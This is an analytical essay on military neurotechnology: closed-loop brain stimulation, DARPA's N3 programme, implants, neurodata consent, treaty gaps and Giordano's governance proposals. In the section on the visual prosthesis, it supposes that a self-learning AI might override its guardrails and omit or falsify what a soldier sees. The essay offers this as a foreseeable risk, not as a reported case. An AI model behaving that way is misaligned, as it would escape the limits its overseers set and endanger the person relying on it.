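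Step 4 depends on stimulation having a reliable effect, but only four months earlier, in his chapter for Wright and colleagues, Giordano cautioned about diffuse, context-dependent effects. This is a serious problem for an automatic trigger because the context changes constantly in combat. The WARP essay cites no trial in which troops performed better after body readings triggered stimulation. A good trial would give some soldiers real stimulation and others a dummy version on the same triggers, and compare their decisions as well as their heart rates.

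Electrodes inside the brain have produced more striking results. Codon's *DARPA Neurotechnology*, a history of the agency's projects, describes a DARPA-funded implant that recorded firing patterns in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and then altered them. Patients did 37% better than their baseline at picking out a picture they had seen shortly before. Researchers tested the implant in more than 40 people, but all of them had epilepsy and the electrodes were temporary. These results are weak evidence of what a headband would do for a healthy soldier.

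Automatic antidotes seem the best of the proposed additions. A detector finds a chemical weapon, a wearable pump delivers the matching antidote, and WARP tracks the soldier's condition so that the pump can adjust the dose. The threat is specific, the remedy is known, and a few minutes may decide whether the soldier lives. A false alarm would still drug a healthy soldier. Giordano and DiEuliis would extend the system to drugs that improve performance, but it is much less clear what doses are right or when soldiers need them.

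In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, security scholar Lukasz Kamienski raises a different objection to closed loops in the brain. He argues that they work below awareness, unlike coffee, whose effect people usually feel, so soldiers may not know why they decided as they did. Some patients with deep brain stimulation have reported feeling like an "electric doll". Kamienski also notes that military projects have so far concentrated on monitoring. One reason is that most non-invasive BCIs still mainly read the brain, according to *Ultrasound Brain–Computer Interfaces for Transcranial Closed-Loop Neuromodulation*, a 2026 review.

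### N3 and the interface without surgery

DARPA tried to combine reading and stimulating the brain in its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme (N3), announced in 2018. It wanted a wearable device that healthy troops could use to control drones or cyber defences. According to DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*, existing non-invasive tools, including EEG and weak direct current through the skull, are not precise or portable enough for advanced uses outside the laboratory. That weakens Giordano and DiEuliis's claim in the WARP essay that stimulation through the skull is "fieldable".

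The technical target was to read from and write to 16 separate channels within 50 milliseconds, in 16 cubic millimetres of brain (a cube about 2.5 millimetres on each side), although users could combine several devices. DARPA chose six teams, described in its *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019). Four planned to work entirely from outside the head. Carnegie Mellon's team, for example, would use ultrasound to guide light into and out of the brain, and overlapping electric fields to stimulate neurons. The other two, Battelle and Rice University, allowed for material to enter the brain without surgery. In Battelle's design, tiny particles near the neurons would turn electrical signals into magnetic ones for an external device to record, and turn magnetic signals into electrical ones to stimulate the neurons.

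Giordano's chapter describes only the particle approach. He expects it to lead to a "vast array" of sensors and transmitters that would read from and write into the brain in real time, and would link people to all of civilisation's recorded information. Even if N3 had fully met its target, it would have been a very small step towards such a system.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*, the teams were to show in the first year that they could read from and write to the brain through the skull, then spend 18 months building devices and testing them on animals before moving to humans. Battelle (2020) announced that its team had reached the second phase. DARPA now marks the programme as complete and lists no results. The lack of listed results is weak evidence of failure, because Codon found that the agency does not keep its project pages up to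 date. Codon also put N3's budget at $125 million or more, and concluded in about 2023 that almost none of DARPA's neurotechnology was widely used by troops or veterans.

The teams' own publications are more informative. Johns Hopkins APL's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface* reports that neural tissue moves by tens of nanometres when neurons fire, which could give future devices a new signal to read. The researchers have not yet recorded that signal through a person's scalp and skull. Firefox, a newer DARPA programme, is working on this problem, starting with experimental models that have a single sensor channel. It covers only reading signals from the brain. *Magnetoelectric Nanoparticle‐Based Wireless Brain–Computer Interface* (2026), a DARPA-funded paper, still describes the particles as a laboratory tool that could become a clinical one.

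### The forecast for 2030

Giordano helped to write a much bolder forecast before any of these results came in. Emanuel, Walper and colleagues (2019), in *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, reported on a year-long study for the Pentagon, with Giordano and DiEuliis among the six authors. They picked four technologies that they thought feasible by 2050:

- eyes that see beyond the visible spectrum;
- a network of light-emitting threads under the skin that controls the muscles;
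- hearing that filters out blasts and amplifies faint sounds;
- brain implants that exchange data with machines and with other people.

They expected the implants to matter most, with special forces, pilots and drone operators using them by 2030 and wider use by 2050. They consulted panels of experts and held a workshop for 50 specialists, but deliberately did not examine how scientists would develop the technology. The dates are therefore informed opinion rather than calculations from a rate of progress.

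The 2030 date now looks too early. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that BCIs had helped severely disabled people in trials to communicate and use robotic limbs, but that these devices were not yet on the market. Johns Hopkins APL put the number of people who had ever received a BCI implant at about 50. Better AI can improve an implant's decoding, but a healthy pilot would still need brain surgery, and in 2019 Emanuel and colleagues acknowledged that researchers did not know whether implantation was reversible. Their prediction that medicine would drive the technology has proved more accurate than the 2030 date.

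### What current devices can read

Devices that don't require surgery have modest aims. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports on a $1.2 million Air Force project with Neurable, which sells headphones containing EEG sensors. In the $500 consumer version, software learns which brainwaves accompany fast, accurate work and which accompany distraction, and suggests a break when the wearer's attention seems to flag. For the Air Force, researchers will compare brainwaves with performance under pressure, for instance on memory tasks after too little sleep, and may put the sensors in helmets or ear protection. The headset estimates states such as fatigue but does not read thoughts. The wearer decides how to respond, so the system isn't a closed loop.

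Giordano warned in the article that enforced use of such devices could create "a very dystopian basis for behavioral control". Neurable's co-founder, Adam Molnar, replied that the system informs people and does not enforce "neurological conformity". The company says it discards brain data it does not need and encrypts the rest, and Molnar said a hacker could not make sense of the remaining data. Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, answered that future AI may be able to decode data leaked today. Molnar accepted that safeguards should come early. But encryption protects data from outsiders, and Giordano is mainly worried about commanders, who would have access to it anyway.

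Implants can do much more. People with paralysis have used Neuralink's device to type, browse the web and play games. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a 2026 review, explains that the system infers intended actions, such as moving a cursor or selecting a letter, and does not transmit thoughts. Most of the information about the device comes from trial registrations and company posts, so public demonstrations are a poor guide to how often it infers the wrong action.

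The Pentagon is also putting $2.3 million into trials of BrainGate, an implant that turns intended speech into sound for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them. Giordano called this advance "foundationally fantastic" but said some might regard it as mind-reading. The implant picks up signals of attempts to move the mouth, so it works only if the user tries to speak. It also has to learn that user's signals, since brain signals differ from person to person, as GAO's 2022 paper *Brain-Computer Interfaces* points out. An interrogator who wanted to use such a device on a prisoner would have to have it surgically implanted and then get the prisoner to cooperate.

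### The prosthesis that edits what a soldier sees

A device that writes to the brain raises a harder problem, because its errors become part of what the user perceives. The Medical Technology Enterprise Consortium, a non-profit backed by the Pentagon, provided $2 million towards a prototype visual prosthesis with a camera. Its chief of strategy, Christopher Steele, described how the prosthesis works to Marine Corps Times. AI decodes brain signals to work out what scene the user is trying to see. It turns the camera's data into artificial signals that the brain interprets as shapes and motion. Then it compares the desired scene with the perceived one and adjusts the signals to add detail.

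Giordano objects that nobody monitors the AI as it adapts. It might leave things out, show false images or delay real ones. A soldier with this prosthesis might cross a road as a truck approaches at 15 metres per second. If the AI has learned to treat the truck as clutter, he won't see it. If the image arrives half a second late, the truck is 7.5 metres closer than it looks. A sighted soldier can look away from a faulty drone screen, but this soldier may have no other view to check. An enemy who hacked the prosthesis could cause the same errors.

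Steele shares the concern about hacking. He says that the system operates only in clinical trials, and that its protections include isolated hardware, encryption and guardrails that stop the AI from adapting in unsafe ways. Giordano replies that a self-learning system may override its guardrails. This is a foreseeable risk, but the article reports no case of it.

The protections Steele lists deal better with intruders than with the AI's own mistakes. Encryption doesn't help if the AI has learned to omit something, and a guardrail can limit changes without showing which changes took place. Engineers could keep a record of what the camera saw and what the brain received, and switch off learning before the user went anywhere dangerous. But the device improves its picture by adapting, so switching off learning would stop that improvement. A blind veteran at home might reasonably accept the risk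 for some sight, but a commander would need much better evidence before sending the same person on patrol.

The objection also applies to the stimulation loop in the WARP essay. Giordano and DiEuliis ask for failsafe mechanisms, but they count it as an advantage that the loop would act "without conscious intervention by the warfighter". It is hard to see why an unmonitored loop would be acceptable for a soldier's judgement if it is too risky for his eyesight.

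## The rules he proposes and the disputes over them

Giordano proposes rules for the soldiers who would wear these devices, for the AI systems that would model adversaries, and for states that might turn brain science into weapons. Most of these rules concern who should check a use of the technology and how, and very few forbid a use outright.

### Consent, data and care after service

Giordano, speaking in a personal capacity, told Marine Corps Times that any use of a person's neurodata requires "ongoing, active informed consent", during and after service. A pilot who agreed to wear an EEG headset could later take it off without losing her post. The armed forces would have to tell her about any harmful effects they discovered, and whether they would keep treating her if something went wrong. They could use her data only for her own wellbeing.

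The wellbeing rule is hard to square with what he proposed later that year. Giordano (2026), in *Beyond Cognitive Screening*, describes a programme called NeuroHOPE that would record a baseline for every service member entering operational training. It would combine brain scans, EEG, sleep, genetic markers and other measurements, then track changes over a whole career. He sets five conditions for handling the data:

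- security as strict as for other highly sensitive medical records;
- clear rules on who owns the data, who may see them and for what purpose;
- a traceable record of how anyone collected, analysed or altered them;
- AI that is transparent, clinically validated and repeatedly checked for bias;
- human oversight of any AI involved in decisions about care, assignment, promotion or retention.

Giordano writes that neurodata must not become an instrument of "career limitation", yet he expects the baselines to inform job assignments and disability decisions. A pilot whose baseline suggests that she copes badly with lost sleep might be moved to a desk. That could be good for the squadron, but her data would not be used for her wellbeing alone. He also asks for consent "where appropriate" but doesn't say when it would be inappropriate. Doctors could keep the brain data to themselves and tell commanders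 only whether someone is fit for a task, much as they do after an eye test. This would be a reasonable compromise, but still an exception to the rule he gave Marine Corps Times.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. Irfan and Sirvent (2025), in *A Matter of National Security*, argue that even a well-designed consent rule is fragile in the US armed forces. The president may waive consent to an investigational medical product in a particular operation, including on grounds of national security. Under the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States*, service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. A court applied that rule in 1981 to a soldier who had been given LSD without his knowledge. Irfan and Sirvent therefore want a public register of adverse effects kept outside the chain of command, funded specialist clinics, and a presumption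 that such injuries result from service. Giordano's proposals need similar measures, because a right to refuse does little to protect soldiers who have nowhere to complain.

He has thought more about what happens after enhanced soldiers are discharged. In *Super Soldiers or Social Burden?*, Annett, Shook and Giordano (2025) point out that reversing an enhancement is as experimental as installing it. Removing a brain implant could do more damage than putting it in, but leaving it would send a veteran into civilian life with working military technology in her head. They propose guidelines for continued care. *No Longer “Super”* (2025) bases a similar duty on reciprocity, because these soldiers compromised their bodies and minds for the state's purposes.

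### Safeguards for AI

Giordano and Annett list five principles for NEURINT, their proposed system for forecasting adversaries' decisions. Its users should disclose analytical assumptions when security permits, include an uncertainty estimate in every assessment, and test the prevailing view against competing models. People should review consequential decisions. Ethical norms, domestic law and international obligations should inform every use.

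The requirement for uncertainty estimates is probably the most useful, because people can later check the estimates against what happened. If the system gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. The disclosure rule is weaker, since an intelligence service could plausibly claim a security exception for almost anything. Giordano and Annett also want independent validation, and they accept that having a human in the process does not make it ethical. But their principles mostly cover how analysts make a forecast, and in the same essay they recommend building NEURINT into the planning of "influence campaigns" without ruling out any audience or method.

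In September 2025 Giordano wrote about a different kind of system, neuromorphic AI, in *Strategic Insights*, the essay series of the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS). Neuromorphic AI is designed to process information more like a brain. In his account, it would weigh several criteria together before acting, change with experience and interpret signals in context. These abilities would help in a confusing battle, but they would also make the system harder to verify, because a test might not predict its behaviour months later.

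He therefore recommends starting with intelligence analysis and decision support, where a human has the final say. Commanders would gradually give the system more autonomy in particular settings as they gained experience and oversight improved. The armed forces would also train specialists and teach operators how complex adaptive systems behave.

This is sensible, but he gives no test for moving from one stage to the next. A system's good record as an adviser is not enough, since human analysts may have been catching its mistakes. Commanders would need to know how often people had overruled the system and who had been right, and they would have to test it again after it learned anything important. There is also pressure to hurry. In a later essay summarised by INSS, Annett and Giordano report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wants AI integrated rapidly across the whole department.

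### The treaty gap

The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) bans biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, and the Chemical Weapons Convention does much the same for toxic chemicals. DeFranco and colleagues argue that these treaties do not account for five developments: the use of neuroscience to enhance a country's own troops, new pathogens made by gene editing or nanoengineering, techniques that change the effects of existing agents, devices used as weapons, and the possibility that a person could act as a "biological agent".

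They also list ways a state could evade the rules. It could hide weapons work inside a company, pay amateur "biohackers" to do it, or attract foreign scientists and patients to a country with lax standards. It could also call the research defensive or exploit the export codes for dual-use goods.

The treaties leave a gap, but other law fills some of it, as three invented cases illustrate. If a laboratory engineered a microbe to damage memory, the BTWC would already cover it, however new the microbe was. If an interrogator strapped an electrical stimulator to a prisoner's head, neither treaty would obviously apply, but the ban on torture would. If a spy stole brain scans to find officials he could blackmail, he would not be using a weapon in the ordinary sense, so his case would fall under criminal and data-protection law.

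The BTWC seems to cover new pathogens more fully than DeFranco and colleagues suggest. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) finds that the treaty has adapted well to new technology because its definition depends on intent rather than a list of germs. Revill, an arms-control expert quoted by AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, also defends the broad definition as a way to future-proof the treaty. Giordano accepts that the definition is broad but complains that it leaves states arguing about when peaceful research becomes preparation for a weapon, and that the treaty provides no inspectors to settle the argument.

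The remedies of DeFranco and colleagues are mainly national. They want the United States to study how neuroS/T could become a weapon and to watch foreign laboratories, funding, recruitment and markets. They also call for rules on access to neurodata, definitions that governments can revise, and steady political and financial support. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, turns to the treaty and makes five proposals:

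1. A "living" annex to the BTWC, updated on a regular schedule, would define new techniques, grade their risks and list agreed signs of suspicious activity.
2. States would make fuller declarations and accept voluntary peer-review visits, and a standing technical body would examine disputed laboratories.
3. Companies everywhere would screen orders for synthetic DNA and check who their customers were.
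4. States would adopt common benchmarks for national controls, building on UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which already obliges them to keep biological weapons from non-state groups. Poorer states would get help.
5. A permanent forum would bring in companies, universities, funders and journals.

These ideas are practical for biotechnology but would do little about brain devices, which the essay mentions once. DNA screening, for example, would not stop somebody misusing a brain stimulator. Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, repeats the call to modernise the convention, again emphasising gene editing and synthetic biology.

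Peer review would also have to overcome the US government's long-standing doubts, since researchers quoted by AFCEA say it has consistently maintained that biological activities are inherently impossible to verify. Giordano's proposal partly allows for this, as it offers greater transparency but does not claim full verification. He also welcomes American plans to use AI to monitor compliance, but warns that violators could use the same algorithms to avoid detection.

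### Four steps and a worst case

In his chapter for Wright and colleagues, Giordano proposes a general method for deciding what to allow. Governments would first find out what a technology can do, who is developing it and why (awareness). They would then measure its benefits, burdens and risks over a set period (quantification), and negotiate ways to reduce the dangers (mitigation). They would repeat the process continuously to catch new threats early (prevention).

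The negotiations are meant to produce "coopetition", a term Giordano borrows from business writing for rivals who co-operate and compete at once. If two countries each made parts that the other needed for brain implants, for example, both would have something to lose by breaking a shared safety rule. But either country could also threaten to cut off supplies, which would give both a reason to leave the arrangement.

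To mitigate risks, he recommends a "minimax/maximin framework". In textbook decision theory, minimax means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Giordano uses the term more loosely to mean keeping risks low and benefits high, with special attention to people who have had the least access to the benefits. The table applies the textbook rule to an automatic brain stimulator. The harm scores are invented for illustration and run from 0 (no harm) to 100. They include both injuries to troops and any advantage lost to a rival.

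| Policy | Harm if the device is sound | Harm if it has a hidden fault | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue it now | 5 | 90 | 90 |
| Test it for two years first | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Under minimax, a planner would test the device first, because the worst-case harm is 30, compared with 90 for issuing it now. A planner who compared average harm might issue it now. If the chance of a fault were 10%, the expected harm would be 13.5 for issuing now and 29 for testing first. Testing would have the lower expected harm only if the chance of a fault were above about 26%.

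The choice also depends on how much the planner fears falling behind. A planner who thought a two-year delay could lose a war might raise the 30 to 95, and minimax would then favour issuing the device at once. The method can clarify a disagreement, but it cannot determine how dangerous the rival is, the main point on which Giordano and his critics disagree.

### Restraint and dominance

In the same chapter, Giordano writes that forward movement in this field "is a given". He reasons that many countries are investing in brain science and that what one develops soon reaches others. Authoritarian rivals may accept fewer ethical constraints, so a democracy that stopped would leave itself exposed. He adds that an armed force exists to keep a power advantage over its adversaries, and that an ethical code that ignored this purpose would have little practical value. He does want limits, drawn partly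 from just war theory, and would prioritize uses that prevent conflict.

Both sides of this argument have some historical support. The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, and the BTWC followed within three years, so restraint by one power can help produce a general rule. But the Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which is the kind of behaviour Giordano fears.

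His point about purpose is weaker, because medical ethics exists to serve medicine and still forbids some experiments that would advance it. Military ethics can likewise take the need to win seriously and still rule out some ways of winning.

The tension is sharpest in Annett and Giordano's *The “Ins” and “Outs” of Cognitive Warfare* (2025). They warn that the United States is on course to lose its dominant global position by 2035, and that China is likely to overtake it in the cognitive field within a decade. One of their recommendations is a multinational policy to "dominate narratives and assert strategic information dominance", to which they attach no ethical or legal conditions.

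A policy like this would reach civilians, perhaps including those of friendly countries. Liberal norms allow a government to argue its case openly to foreigners, but not to manipulate them covertly. Annett and Giordano don't say which they have in mind, though they describe deception and distraction as long-standing parts of deterrence. Covert manipulation would be hard to reconcile with Giordano's standard for soldiers, who could refuse a headset, because foreign voters can't refuse an influence campaign they don't know about.

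The call for dominance also fits badly with coopetition, which depends on neither side being able to dominate. Giordano might reply that rivals negotiate seriously only with a strong opponent. That may be true, but he does not say what the United States should offer to give up once it is strong.

*Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that a race could start if governments come to believe that the best protection against weaponised neurotechnology is to develop it themselves. Fear of falling behind could then lead them to drop safeguards. The report does not find that this has happened. Irfan and Sirvent object to the premise, saying that people who present enhancement as inevitable treat a policy choice as something that can only be managed. They also complain that debates about soldiers' consent leave out the civilians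 whom enhanced forces may harm.

### Limits on purpose, and the law now

Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation wants "clear limits" on the purposes for which armed forces may develop neurotechnology and use neural data. He told Marine Corps Times that the American military would be no different from any other without standards of its own, and cited MKUltra, the CIA programme that tested LSD on soldiers and others. He and Giordano agree about consent and oversight, but Genser would settle the permitted purposes in advance, while Giordano would mostly weigh each use as it arose. A limit on purpose might, for example, allow a headset to detect fatigue but forbid its use to test loyalty, even if the soldier had signed a consent form.

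Some officers may be open to such limits. In *Neuroenhancements in the Military*, a pilot study of staff officers' attitudes, workshop participants thought it would seriously violate human dignity to use implants that let someone remotely manipulate a soldier's thinking or senses. A pilot study can't show how common that view is, but this one suggests that banning remote control would be a good place to start.

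UNIDIR is more cautious about new law. It considers new international processes for neurotechnology "premature for now" and would look first at export controls, designed not to keep medical devices from patients. It also notes that most UN discussion has taken place in the Human Rights Council and UNESCO, and little in disarmament forums. UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

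The law of war already applies to these devices, though lawyers are still working out how. A soldier who surrenders is normally protected from attack, but if her implant still controls a drone, it is unclear whether she has stopped fighting. Responsibility is another problem because, as UNIDIR explains, a user may be unable to tell a machine's input from her own thoughts, and a court might then struggle to decide who chose to fire. The human oversight Giordano demands does not solve this, because it depends on the human's judgement being separate from the machine's.

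Privacy law currently gives soldiers little protection. In early 2026, Marine Corps Times listed California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana as the four American states that protected neural data, though Connecticut's protection was not due to take effect until July. All four use consumer privacy law, which is aimed at companies, not military commanders. Chile has gone further, with a constitutional amendment protecting "mental integrity". According to the Neurorights Foundation, neither US federal regulations nor international human rights law specifically protects mental privacy or neural data.

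No government or treaty body appears to have adopted any of Giordano's proposals as he wrote them, although some resemble existing policy. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons already requires human judgement over the use of force. The Pentagon is also replacing its computerised test of troops' cognition, but Giordano proposed NeuroHOPE in response to that decision, and it would go much further. The Air Force laboratory working with Neurable says it anonymises brain data during experiments and fully informs volunteers beforehand, both of which are ordinary research practice. His rule allowing people to refuse without penalty will matter more if the headsets become standard equipment.
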